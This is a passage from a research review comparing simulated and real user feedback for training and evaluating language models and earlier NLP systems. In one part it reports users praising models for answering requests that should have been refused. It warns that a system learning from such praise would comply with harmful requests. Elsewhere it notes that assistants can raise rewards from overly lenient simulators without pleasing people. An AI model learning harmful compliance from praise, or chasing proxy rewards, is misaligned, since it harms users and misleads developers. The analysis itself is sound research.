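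A simulator can beat the ceiling without being realistic. If 70% of people like an answer and the rest dislike it, two people chosen at random agree about it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulator that always outputs "like" matches a random person's rating 70% of the time, although it never represents the people who dislike the answer. The ceiling is therefore safer to use with measures that compare populations.

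It also matters whose ratings set the ceiling. In Meshi and colleagues' study, shoppers rated their own satisfaction turn by turn after each task, and outside raters then guessed those ratings from the transcript. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings (Kendall's τ again) was only 0.155. A language model's ratings correlated about as weakly with the shoppers' ratings (0.165), but much more strongly with the outside raters' (0.579). A simulator that agrees with annotators as well as they agree with each other may therefore still be a poor guide to what users felt.

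### Why passing for human is a weak test

Many studies show people real and simulated users and ask which is which. *State of the Art of User Simulation approaches for conversational information retrieval* (Erbacher, Soulier and Denoyer, 2021), an early survey, describes a rule-based simulator for film recommendations. 36% of reviewers mistook it for a real user, and another 23% were undecided.

*UXSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of people searching the web, makes the strongest claim for this kind of test, saying that the best test is "whether a human expert finds its behavior believable". Its evidence is that ten graduate students preferred the logs of a language-model simulator to those of a rule-based one on a single search task. The students saw no logs from real users, so they judged which simulator seemed more human without being able to compare either with real behavior.

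If a judge fails to spot a simulator, the judge may just be bad at the task. On the shopping conversations, a language model without special training was right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a method that only counted words was right 92% of the time.

Judges also respond to how a user writes, whereas a learner or a benchmark depends on what the user decides. A simulated customer can sound natural while approving a broken product. A simulator that is easy to detect can also be accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller's judge nearly always recognised a plain simulator with no persona as simulated, yet that simulator reproduced the agent's real success rate better than several more lifelike ones.

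### Which measure suits which purpose?

Bernard and Balog argue that a simulator for training should behave as real users do in the same situation, while one for evaluation should predict how well a system will perform. They ranked simulators by both standards, and the rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. This is weak evidence, because each ranking had only four simulators and they used a formula with hand-picked weights to decide which conversations had succeeded. The distinction between training and evaluation is still sound, and evaluation includes two different tasks, ranking systems and predicting satisfaction.

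For **training**, effect match matters most. Harsh raters mostly did little harm in the translation experiment described earlier, but a learner can't learn from a simulator that complains equally about good and bad answers. The stance gap, or a similar comparison for errors, directly tests effect match. The F1 score for criticism also checks whether the complaints are about the right outputs.

When simulated feedback is used to rank systems, the ranking should be compared with one from real users, using Kendall's τ and the size of the gaps between systems. People don't have to repeat the whole experiment. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard ones. If the systems' order changes with real users, the simulated ranking isn't safe to use.

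**Forecasting satisfaction** needs level match, because the aim is to predict the score itself. Bernard and Balog require the simulated and real scores to differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε. A bank that wants to predict its approval rate to within five percentage points would set ε at 0.05. For individual ratings, the equivalent is the mean absolute error between the simulated ratings and those the users themselves reported.

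## What feedback do real users give, and how useful is it?

The measures in the last section require real feedback for comparison, which comes mainly from two kinds of record. Some products log every press of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Researchers also search conversation logs for messages in which a user comments on the previous answer or asks again because that answer was no good. The two sources lead to different estimates of how often people react and how satisfied they are.

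### How often do people press the buttons?

In August 2022 Meta put its BlenderBot 3 chatbot on a public website, where users could mark any of its messages with a thumbs up or down. *BlenderBot 3* reports that, in early logs, users reacted to 6.6% of 15,088 messages from a small version and 7.0% of 9,197 from a large one. The share of users who react at some point is far higher than the 6.5% that Ai and colleagues took from this source and describe as a share of users. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) examined 227,637 conversations from the site's first three and a half months in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, and found that 31% of users had given feedback. Reactions appeared in 19% of conversations, but only about 4% of the bot's messages received one.

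These reactions were concentrated in a minority of conversations. The average conversation had 12 messages from the bot, so if each message had an independent 4% chance of a reaction, about 39% of conversations would contain one, twice the real share. Differences in conversation length explain some of this gap, but it also seems that a few users react often while most never do. A simulator that draws each reaction separately can match the overall rate but still spread the feedback over too many users.

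People at work use the feedback buttons even less. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Visitors to BlenderBot's site had come to try out a chatbot, whereas the developers had a job to finish, so 0.6% is probably the better guide for a workplace assistant. A simulator set to 6.5% would then supply about ten times too much feedback.

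The balance of likes and dislikes also varies between products. BlenderBot's feedback was evenly split, while 86% of ChatGPT's was likes. ChatGPT's answers in 2025 were surely better than BlenderBot's in 2022, but the products also had different users and different buttons, so it isn't safe to assume either ratio for another product.

### What do users write in their next message?

Many people who ignore the buttons react in words. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) looked for such reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. One author read the first 300 conversations with more than one turn. Of the 223 that were in English and not offensive, 77 (35%) contained feedback.

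Users gave 101 pieces of feedback. In 37, they repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 they asked for something the answer should have included. In another 18 they said what was wrong and how to fix it, in 13 they said only that the answer was wrong, and in nine they expressed approval or thanks. Only the last two groups, 22 in total, are simple verdicts like those produced by comparing an answer with a gold label.

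Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They drew 34 of these at random from WildChat, a collection of chats from a free service built on GPT models. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors had already found feedback in the other 75 conversations, so those can't be used to estimate how common feedback is.

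The scheme counts more than complaints as feedback, which makes such high rates easier to believe. For example, it counts the request "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot did not fully satisfy the user. But a user who thinks of axis labels only after seeing the plot may be perfectly happy with it.

Nam and colleagues used a narrower definition. They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the tone of every message that followed an answer. It rated about 7% of the developers' turns negative and about 1% positive. Two of the researchers labelled a sample themselves and agreed with 85% of the model's negative labels but only 75% of its neutral ones. Since the model labelled three-quarters of all turns neutral, it may have missed more expressions of feeling than it found.

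| Source | Data | How feedback was detected | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BlenderBot 3* | 24,285 chatbot messages | Buttons | 6.6% to 7.0% of messages |
| Xu and colleagues | 227,637 conversations with the same chatbot | Buttons | 19% of conversations |
| Nam and colleagues | 36,000 turns by 372 developers | Buttons | 0.6% of turns |
| Nam and colleagues | The same turns | Language model rating the tone | 8% of turns |
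| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) | 223 conversations | Human reader | 35% of conversations |
| Liu and colleagues | 34 conversations | Human readers | 88% of second messages |

Most written feedback in these studies is negative, although most button presses on ChatGPT are positive. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors sensibly suggest that this is because correcting a chatbot helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it gains the user nothing. ChatGPT may be an exception, because by July 2025 a classifier found satisfaction in users' next messages more than four times as often as dissatisfaction. However, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on that research, reports that people who judged user satisfaction in 149 conversations barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.13).

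Automatic detection adds its own errors. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to search for feedback in the conversations they had read. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human reader's. They then ran it on 334,319 conversations and collected 173,859 pieces of feedback. If the same error rate held, a human reader would have accepted only about 75,000 of them, though some of the rejected cases were debatable. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which found only 36% of the feedback in their fully labelled conversations. Current models would probably do better, but a simulator tuned to figures like these would partly copy the detector's mistakes.

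### Who reacts, and who stays silent?

The few people who react don't do so at random, so their feedback isn't a fair sample. Xu and colleagues took samples of BlenderBot's messages and had three crowdworkers judge each message by majority vote. The crowdworkers approved 89.7% of the messages that users had liked and 82.5% of those that had received no reaction. They approved about half of the disliked messages on average, ranging from 38% to 71% depending on the user's stated reason.

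Combining these rates with the number of messages in each group suggests that users disliked only about 6% of the messages that crowdworkers would have called bad, and gave no feedback on nearly all the rest. About one in ten likes went to a message that the crowdworkers called bad, whereas MemoryBench's simulated users almost never like a bad answer.

The crowdworkers' verdicts can also be wrong, since they were judging other people's conversations. Their agreement with users also depends on the voting rule. An earlier check in *BlenderBot 3* counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, and crowdworkers then agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Under the later majority vote, they agreed with 90% of likes and about half of dislikes. The two checks used different samples, but a stricter standard for approval lowers agreement with likes and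 raises agreement with dislikes.

About 30% of participants tested the bot's limits or sent it toxic messages. In their conversations, users liked 1.5% of the bot's messages, compared with 2.6% in ordinary conversations, and the crowdworkers agreed with those likes less often.

Other users react by leaving. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of each developer's messages over four weeks with whether the developer used the assistant again in the next four. Developers with a more negative tone were slightly less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation. Some people may also have left because their project had ended. But the study probably understates the link, because it included only people who had made more than ten requests. That threshold was based on median use, so it would have excluded roughly half of all users, including anyone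 who disliked the assistant and gave up at once.

A product can look better than it is when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 users are satisfied. If 10 of the 20 dissatisfied users leave, the share of satisfied users rises from 80% to 89%, even though the answers haven't improved. A simulation that gives every user a fixed number of turns can't reproduce this effect.

People may also stop giving feedback because it seems to achieve nothing. Researchers from Adobe and Johns Hopkins University interviewed users of conversational AI and watched them try out prototypes. According to Adobe's *Better AI requires better human collaboration*, the systems often forgot what users had told them a few messages earlier, and users could not easily tell whether their feedback had been understood. Some stopped giving feedback because of how the system had handled their earlier comments,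 but most behaviour models use only the latest answer.

### Does training on real feedback help?

In an early study, training on answers that users liked improved a model, but most of the improvement came from seeing examples of conversation, and the users' approval added little. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on about 8,400 answers that had drawn positive feedback. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 78% of comparisons, and in 75% when the model was trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats instead.

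Liu and colleagues tried to use what the complaints said. They collected requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, the first from the request alone and the second after reading the old answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on either 20,000 answers of the first kind or 20,000 of the second. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests.

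The table shows the results for WildChat data on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. The tests use different scales, and higher scores are better on both.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
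| Random requests, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised requests, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised requests, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Reading the complaints helped on the short questions and clearly hurt on the longer requests. With LMSYS data, the complaints again lowered both WildBench scores. On MT-Bench, they helped Vicuna and made no real difference to Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench's requests. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may then follow those instructions less closely.

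Positive feedback can also be misleading. In both collections, the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. A system that learned to repeat whatever users praised would learn to answer such requests.

Developers can filter out some bad feedback by looking at each user's whole record. *BlenderBot 3* describes a test in which half the users were "trolls" who gave malicious input. With ordinary training, the error rate was 31%, compared with 4% without trolls. Removing suspicious messages one by one cut the rate to 19%, and it fell to 12% when the filter also considered who had sent them. This was a purpose-built test, and a user who sincerely praises a harmful answer may be harder to detect than a troll.

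### Does the evaluation hide the value of feedback?

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is valuable and that the usual way of testing it hides this. They ran the same comparison on real conversations and on artificial errors, where they knew what was wrong.

The artificial errors were based on answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four damaged versions of each answer. It swapped a cause with its effect in one, left out a crucial detail in another, replaced a name or number in the third, and reversed a piece of logic in the fourth. It also wrote a short complaint about each of the 2,000 damaged answers, such as "You put < instead of >". Human annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and confirmed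 that 92% were now wrong.

The real feedback came from ShareLM, a collection of public conversations with language models. A language model extracted the feedback, and the researchers discarded the praise. Gemini 3 Flash then classified each remaining comment by whether it would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, and 47.9% met this criterion. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

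A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the answers, once with the feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the problem.

| Model and type of feedback | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, artificial errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Large model, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
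| Small model, artificial errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Small model, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

(The paper also gives slightly lower figures, 42.7% and 77.9%, for the small model on artificial errors.)

With feedback, the large model's failures fell by roughly two-thirds in both settings. The result for artificial errors is less impressive than it looks because the complaint included instructions for fixing the mistake. Less informative complaints helped less. On a smaller sample, a complaint that identified the problem but not the solution raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points for the large model and 17 for the small one. A complaint stating only that the answer was wrong, which is all a thumbs down conveys, raised it by about 3 and 10 points.

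The 19-point gain on real feedback is much less certain than the 9-point gain on artificial errors. When human annotators checked the judge's decisions, their agreement with it (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81 on artificial errors but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. Real users often say that something is wrong without saying what a right answer would look like, so it is hard to tell whether a revision has fixed it. The judge was also asked whether the revision addressed the user's comment, which favours a model that has read the comment.

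The researchers then used the more common test, in which a judge sees two revisions side by side and picks the better one without seeing the feedback. On real conversations, the judge preferred the revision the large model made without feedback in 55% of cases and the one it made with feedback in 33%. This doesn't necessarily mean that feedback is useless or harmful, because the judge did badly on 205 artificial errors that the large model had fixed only with the help of feedback. It chose the corrected answer in just 54.6% of these cases, and in most of the others it preferred the answer that was still wrong.

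Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge was swayed by style. Models that received no feedback focused more on tone and layout, while those that received it made more changes to the content. They also found that models have trouble judging errors they can't correct themselves. Gemini 3 Flash picked the small model's corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. An LLM simulator without a gold label would probably have the same weakness and tend to approve the mistakes that a user's complaint would be most useful for catching.

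This is a good reply to part of the case made by Liu and colleagues. They also compared revisions written with and without feedback, and their scoring model rated the ones with feedback higher only 19% of the time when it was not given the user's complaint. But the figure was still only 48% when the model was given the complaint, and hidden feedback doesn't explain that. The reply also doesn't explain the poor WildBench results, because Don-Yehiya and her co-authors did not train any models. They expect their findings to carry over to training but have not yet shown this.

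The two sets of results are compatible if feedback is more useful for fixing a single answer than for teaching a model something general. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The comment is very useful for revising that recipe, but a model trained to produce the vegan version from the original request would learn to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. The 2026 experiments filtered out such comments, while Liu and colleagues trained on negative feedback without such a filter.

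### What can't a gold label supply?

The vegan recipe is also a problem for simulation, because a dataset's gold label is fixed before the conversation begins and can't record a wish that the user forms or reveals only after seeing an answer. A simulated user that checks the recipe against the label would approve it and end the conversation. Researchers can write a hidden preference into the simulated user's instructions, but then they have to decide in advance what people will want and when people will mention it.

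Much of the feedback that failed the 2026 relevance test was about taste, such as a request for a shorter answer or a different tone. Two people can reasonably want opposite things from the same answer, and a single label can match only one of them. Roughly half of the real criticism in that study was specific to the user in ways like this. Feedback simulated from labels consists almost entirely of criticism that would apply to anyone who asked the question. That makes it cleaner to learn from, but a system trained on it isn't trained to tell a mistake from a personal preference.

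Datasets also contain only the requests that somebody thought to include. Xu and colleagues point out that members of the public may choose different topics from paid crowdworkers, and many of BlenderBot's visitors used it in ways that few dataset builders would plan for. The bank's 77 intents have the same limit. If a customer writes about a service the bank launched last week, none of the intents will fit her message, and a simulation built from the old messages will never include her complaint.

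## Do systems learn the same from people as from simulated feedback?

The most direct way to check a simulation is to train one system on simulated feedback, train a copy on feedback from people, and compare the two. Few research teams have done this. Most of the evidence dates from 2016 to 2023 and comes from small systems that answered questions about films, translated talks and product listings, or looked things up on a map. Those systems are out of date, but how people judge outputs has probably changed less than the models have.

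A fair comparison changes only the source of the feedback, so both copies of the system should learn by the same method from the same number of verdicts on the same outputs. Only the experiments on talks and films met these conditions.

### Students rating translated talks

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to improve a German-to-English translation system on TED talks, a kind of text it had not seen in training. They picked 800 translated sentences, which 16 university students who knew both languages rated from 1 to 5. In another task, 14 students chose the better translation from each of 400 pairs. The students saw the German sentence but no reference translation. The simulated feedback was the sentence-level BLEU score of each of the same 800 translations.

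The students disagreed a lot with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the choices between pairs. Adjusting for how harsh or generous each student was raised alpha for the ratings to 0.28. Individual students weren't very consistent either, with an average alpha of 0.40 between their first and second ratings of the same translations.

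Even so, the system learned almost exactly as much from the students as from the program. Its BLEU score before any feedback was 27.0.

| How the system used the feedback | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Learned directly from the 800 scores | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Learned from a reward model trained on the scores | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Learned from a reward model trained on choices between pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |

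A **reward model** predicts the score that any translation would get, so the translation system can train on sentences that nobody has rated. The simulation also correctly predicted that ratings would be more useful than choices between two translations.

Part of this close match comes from the design, though. Eight hundred ratings are too few to train a reward model, so Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler added 90,000 translations of other texts, scored by BLEU. These made up about 80% of the training batches for every reward model, including those trained on human ratings.

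The students' ratings were also much better than a company could expect to get. The researchers had chosen pairs of translations that differed clearly in quality, and they averaged the ratings over students. By the standard Spearman-Brown formula, if one rating has a reliability of 0.28, the average of *n* ratings has a reliability of

0.28*n* / (1 + 0.28(*n* − 1)),

which is 0.44 for two raters and 0.86 for 16. A translation on a website may get only one rating.

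The amount of feedback mattered more than its source. When the program scored every translation the system tried, as most simulations do, BLEU rose by 5.5 points to 32.5. A researcher who ran only that simulation would have expected five times the gain that the system got from the students.

### Shoppers' star ratings on eBay

Kreutzer and Riezler had also worked with real customers, with very different results. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from eBay's Spanish site, which showed machine translations of English product titles. Shoppers could hover over a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. The data included about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. For the simulation, a program scored translations of 62,162 titles by BLEU.

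The simpler of the system's two learning methods made each logged translation more likely in proportion to its score. The other also used a model to predict scores for translations outside the log. As a check, the researchers shuffled the scores so that each translation got another's score.

| Learning method | Shoppers' ratings | Simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Scores of logged translations | 28.19 | 30.19 |
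| The same scores, shuffled | 28.19 | 28.20 |
| Logged and predicted scores | 28.41 | 31.11 |

Shuffling the simulated ratings removed their whole benefit, but shuffling the shoppers' ratings made no difference, so the system learned nothing from them that it couldn't have learned from random ratings. This is stronger evidence than the gap between the two columns, because the logs also contained different translations. Shoppers rated translations from eBay's production system, while the simulated ratings were for translations from the system being trained.

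To find out what was wrong with the ratings, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same titles. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). eBay had not told shoppers what the stars meant, and half of the titles had an average of five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues suspect that some people were rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase.

Even with written instructions, the experts barely agreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12). Product titles are strings of keywords, so their translations are hard to rate. Shoppers gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds an average of one star, while experts gave it 4.66. The translation had left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from "Purple King" to the end of another variety's name, so the shoppers' low rating was not obviously wrong.

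Nguyen and colleagues' simulations did not reveal this failure because the simulated raters' errors averaged out. Averaging cannot recover a signal from ratings that are unrelated to translation quality. A later overview by the Heidelberg group, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), cites the eBay logs as a case where noise in human feedback may prevent learning completely.

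The log was useful even without its ratings. When the researchers treated all the logged translations as correct, BLEU rose to 34.47. Using only those with five stars gave 34.35, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, differences too small to be significant. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on relevant examples, as it did with the chatbot that Don-Yehiya and her co-authors trained on liked answers.

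### What shoppers' searches revealed

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues had more success with feedback that shoppers gave unintentionally. When someone searched eBay in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the original query. The researchers removed cases where the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong, which left 164,065 records, 15% of the original collection.

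The queries showed which words shoppers use. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the translated title used "cerradura", which more often means a door lock. The researchers rewarded the system for each word in its translation that matched the query, which taught it to prefer "candado".

Training on the clicked titles alone raised BLEU from 28.38 to 34.39, and adding the reward for matching words raised it only to 34.52. The reward had a larger effect on the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles, which rose from 46.0% to 63.2% after training on the clicked titles and to 68.1% with the reward. The feedback therefore helped mainly with vocabulary, and the measure that showed this was very close to the one the system was trained to improve. The feedback also had side effects. In one title for shoe boxes, the system picked up the word "para" (for)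 from a query but dropped the word for "women".

A simulation that scores titles against a reference could not have predicted this result, because it produces no query. The shopper's query is in effect part of a reference translation, while the click shows only that the title seemed worth viewing.

### Comments from film fans who had the answers

In an earlier experiment at Facebook, written feedback also worked better than verdicts alone. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) built a bot that answered questions about films. After training on 1,000 questions labelled with the correct answers, it answered 33.3% of new questions correctly. It then answered another 10,000 questions, and Mechanical Turk workers wrote a short comment on each answer, such as "Yep! That's when it came out."

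The researchers also wrote a program to comment on the same 10,000 answers. One version indicated only whether the answer was right. Another also gave the correct answer whenever the bot was wrong. A third switched between the two at random, which Li and colleagues considered closest to what people do.

The bot learned from the comments by trying to predict them, which requires some information about whether an answer is right. It also imitated answers that earned a numerical reward. These rewards came from the gold labels in every version, including the one with human comments. The table shows the bot's accuracy on about 8,000 test questions.

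| Comments on the bot's answers | No rewards on the new answers | A reward for every correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, right or wrong only | 38.2% | 40.8% |
| Written by workers | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| Simulated, a mixture | 45.9% | 47.8% |
| Simulated, with the answer after each mistake | 47.3% | 49.4% |

The workers' comments were more useful than simulated verdicts because some contained the right answer or a hint. For example, when the bot named a genre instead of the writer of *Coraline*, a worker explained the mistake and suggested two better answers. The comments were less useful than the simulated mixture, probably because people phrase things in many ways, while the program chose from a few fixed sentences.

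The best simulated feedback comes from a program that confirms right answers and corrects wrong ones. This reveals every gold label in sentence form, so it isn't really bandit feedback. The model trained on it reached 49.4%, close to the 47.6% that the same kind of model reached when trained in the ordinary way on 10,000 gold labels.

In this experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a bot could learn from varied human wording when the judgements behind it were already correct, and it mostly could. They showed workers the correct answer next to the bot's, asked them to vary their responses, and warned that they would reject work that repeated the same phrases. Because the workers could see the correct answer, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can judge answers.

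### Nine people checking map queries

There are ways to help people judge an output besides giving them a gold label. Lawrence and Riezler worked on a system that turns English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a map database that volunteers maintain. Most people can't read these queries, and the results are no easier to check. For example, the database lists 951 hotels in Paris, which is too many for users to count to check the system's answer.

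They therefore had a program translate each query into a form with simple statements about details such as the town, the kind of place and whether the user wants a number or a location. The user marks each statement as right or wrong, and can hover over an unfamiliar map term to see a description. Nine people filled in forms for 995 queries, taking 16.4 seconds per form on average and under ten seconds for most. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, compare this work to proofreading, since users mark mistakes but don't have to correct them.

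The answers on the form also let the system learn from the correct parts of a wrong query. For the simulated feedback, a program compared 22,765 queries with their gold queries, either as a whole or word by word. The system's F1 score was 57.45 before any feedback, and the table shows how many points it gained. "Reweighted" methods include a correction that keeps the system from overfitting to the logged queries.

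| What the system learned from | 995 human judgements | 22,765 simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Fully approved queries only | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| Verdicts on whole queries | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| Verdicts on whole queries, reweighted | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Verdicts on parts of queries | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Verdicts on parts of queries, reweighted | +0.99 | +6.96 |

(The text of both papers also gives the largest gain as 7.45, but the scores in their tables differ by 6.96.)

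The same method performed best with simulated feedback as with human feedback, and the systems trained on each fixed similar mistakes. Of the queries that became correct, about 90% with human feedback and 87% with simulated feedback had previously contained a wrong map term. The other methods ranked differently, with a Kendall's τ of 0.4 between the two rankings, though the gains from human feedback are so close together that chance could explain the differences.

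Simulated judgements produced seven times the improvement that human ones did, but there were 23 times as many of them. Per judgement, the human feedback helped about three times as much, which is unsurprising because systems usually learn the most from their first examples. A simulation on the same 995 queries would have shown which kind of judgement is more useful and would have been easy to run, but neither paper's comparison includes one.

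The nine users approved every statement for 531 of the 995 queries, or 53%, while the program found that 46% of its queries matched the gold query exactly. If the first 1,000 questions were typical of the rest, chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Users may have accepted valid queries that differed from the gold one, or they may have missed mistakes. These explanations have opposite implications for the quality of the feedback, and the approval rates don't show which is right.

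### Did people deliver what a simulation had promised?

Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) used the simulated reader described earlier, which approved or rejected phrases marked in a passage, and presented their results as a basis for learning from people. That work led to *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tried learning from Mechanical Turk workers.

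Each worker picked a topic and an aspect of it, such as "Saladin" and "Death", and asked a question without seeing the Wikipedia paragraph the system would search. The system then marked an answer in the paragraph or indicated that there was none, and the worker rated the response "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong". After every 200 interactions or so, the researchers retrained the system on the feedback and deployed the new version to users. Over nine rounds, its F1 score rose from 39 to 67.

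Feedback from people produced gains of the kind seen in the earlier simulation. The sizes of the gains aren't comparable, though, because almost everything about the two studies was different.

| | Simulation (2022) | Study with people (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | From existing datasets | Asked by users who didn't know the answer |
| Answer in the passage? | Always | Not always |
| Feedback | Right or wrong | Correct, partially correct or wrong |
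| Amount of feedback | Up to 117,384 verdicts | A little over 1,800 |
| Errors in the feedback | Label errors, plus 0%, 8% or 20% reversed at random | 18% in a sample of 100 |
| Model | SpanBERT | DeBERTaV3, a newer model |
| Labelled examples at the start | 64 to 1,024 | Usually 512 or fewer |
| When the model learned | After each batch, or once at the end | After each round |

The biggest obstacle to comparing the two is the amount of feedback. Even the models in the simulation that started with 1,024 labelled examples needed at least a quarter of the available verdicts to reach their best scores, or tens of thousands on most datasets. The simulation's published final scores therefore can't be used to predict the effect of 1,800 verdicts. The F1 scores also measure different skills, since the users' system had to recognise questions that couldn't be answered from the passage.

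Those questions caused a problem that the simulation could not have revealed. In pilot studies, the system too often predicted that a passage contained no answer. In one interaction with a user, it predicted that a paragraph didn't give the percentage of white people in Reno, when the paragraph gave it as 74.2%. Gao, Chen and colleagues set a penalty of −1 for wrongly predicting that there was no answer, compared with −0.1 for marking a wrong phrase. The choice of reward values had made no significant difference in the simulation. The team also gave the model a separate component for classifying questions as answerable or not. According to their conference poster, performance fell over the rounds without this component.

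The 18% error rate is close to the higher of the two simulated rates, which ruined a weak starting model but left stronger ones mostly unharmed. The real system started with an F1 of 39 and learned steadily, so the simulation seems to have modelled the effect of noise roughly correctly for this task. The "partially correct" button may also have helped by giving unsure users an alternative to a false verdict.

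The simulation also correctly predicted that a model trained on one dataset could use feedback to adapt to another. A model trained on news articles adapted to the workers' questions, although its original training data had no unanswerable questions.

We can't tell from the study how often the users' verdicts matched those a program would have given, because no question had both a user's verdict and that user's own answer. To build a test set of questions just like the ones users were asking, the researchers asked some workers, at random, to answer their own question instead of judging the system's answer.

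### Training on a simulator and testing on people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained on it performs with real people. The researchers trained a separate assistant with each of several simulated users. Participants then talked to the assistants and said which they preferred.

One simulator was a language model prompted to role-play a user. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards from the simulator, but people preferred that assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 percentage points). The assistant may still have improved slightly, but its rising reward during training was not evidence that people would like it better.

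Unlike the older experiments, this one had no assistant that learned from real feedback. The result therefore shows that the simulator failed, but not that human feedback would have worked. A plausible cause is that the simulator was too easy to please. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated users are too cooperative and give more positive feedback than people do, and such feedback would do little to improve an assistant in ways that only a demanding user would notice.

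Better simulators may help. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, published in October 2026, describes simulators trained on logs of real conversations. Before each message, they write out the user's private reaction to the assistant's last answer and rate that answer. These ratings could serve as a reward for training assistants. The simulators resemble real users more closely than those without this step, but that doesn't guarantee that an assistant trained on their ratings would please people.

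### Which features of the feedback mattered?

The next table lists the older experiments. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy for films, BLEU for translations, and F1 for the other two.

| Task | People and feedback | What helped them judge | Gain from people | Gain from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film questions | Mechanical Turk workers, 10,000 comments | The correct answers | 10.8 | 7.5 to 16.1 |
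| TED talks | 16 students, ratings of 800 translations | Knowledge of both languages | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| eBay titles | Shoppers, 148,000 star ratings | The English title | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Map queries | 9 users, 995 forms | Statements in plain English | 1.0 | 7.0, from 23 times the feedback |
| Wikipedia questions | Mechanical Turk workers, over 1,800 verdicts | The passage | 28 | No matching simulation |

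The form of the feedback can't explain why eBay's ratings failed, since the students also used a five-point scale. The two sets of ratings differed in who gave them, why, and how many people rated each translation. The students had instructions and nothing else to rate, while the shoppers had come to buy something. Of the titles shoppers rated, 66% were rated on only one occasion.

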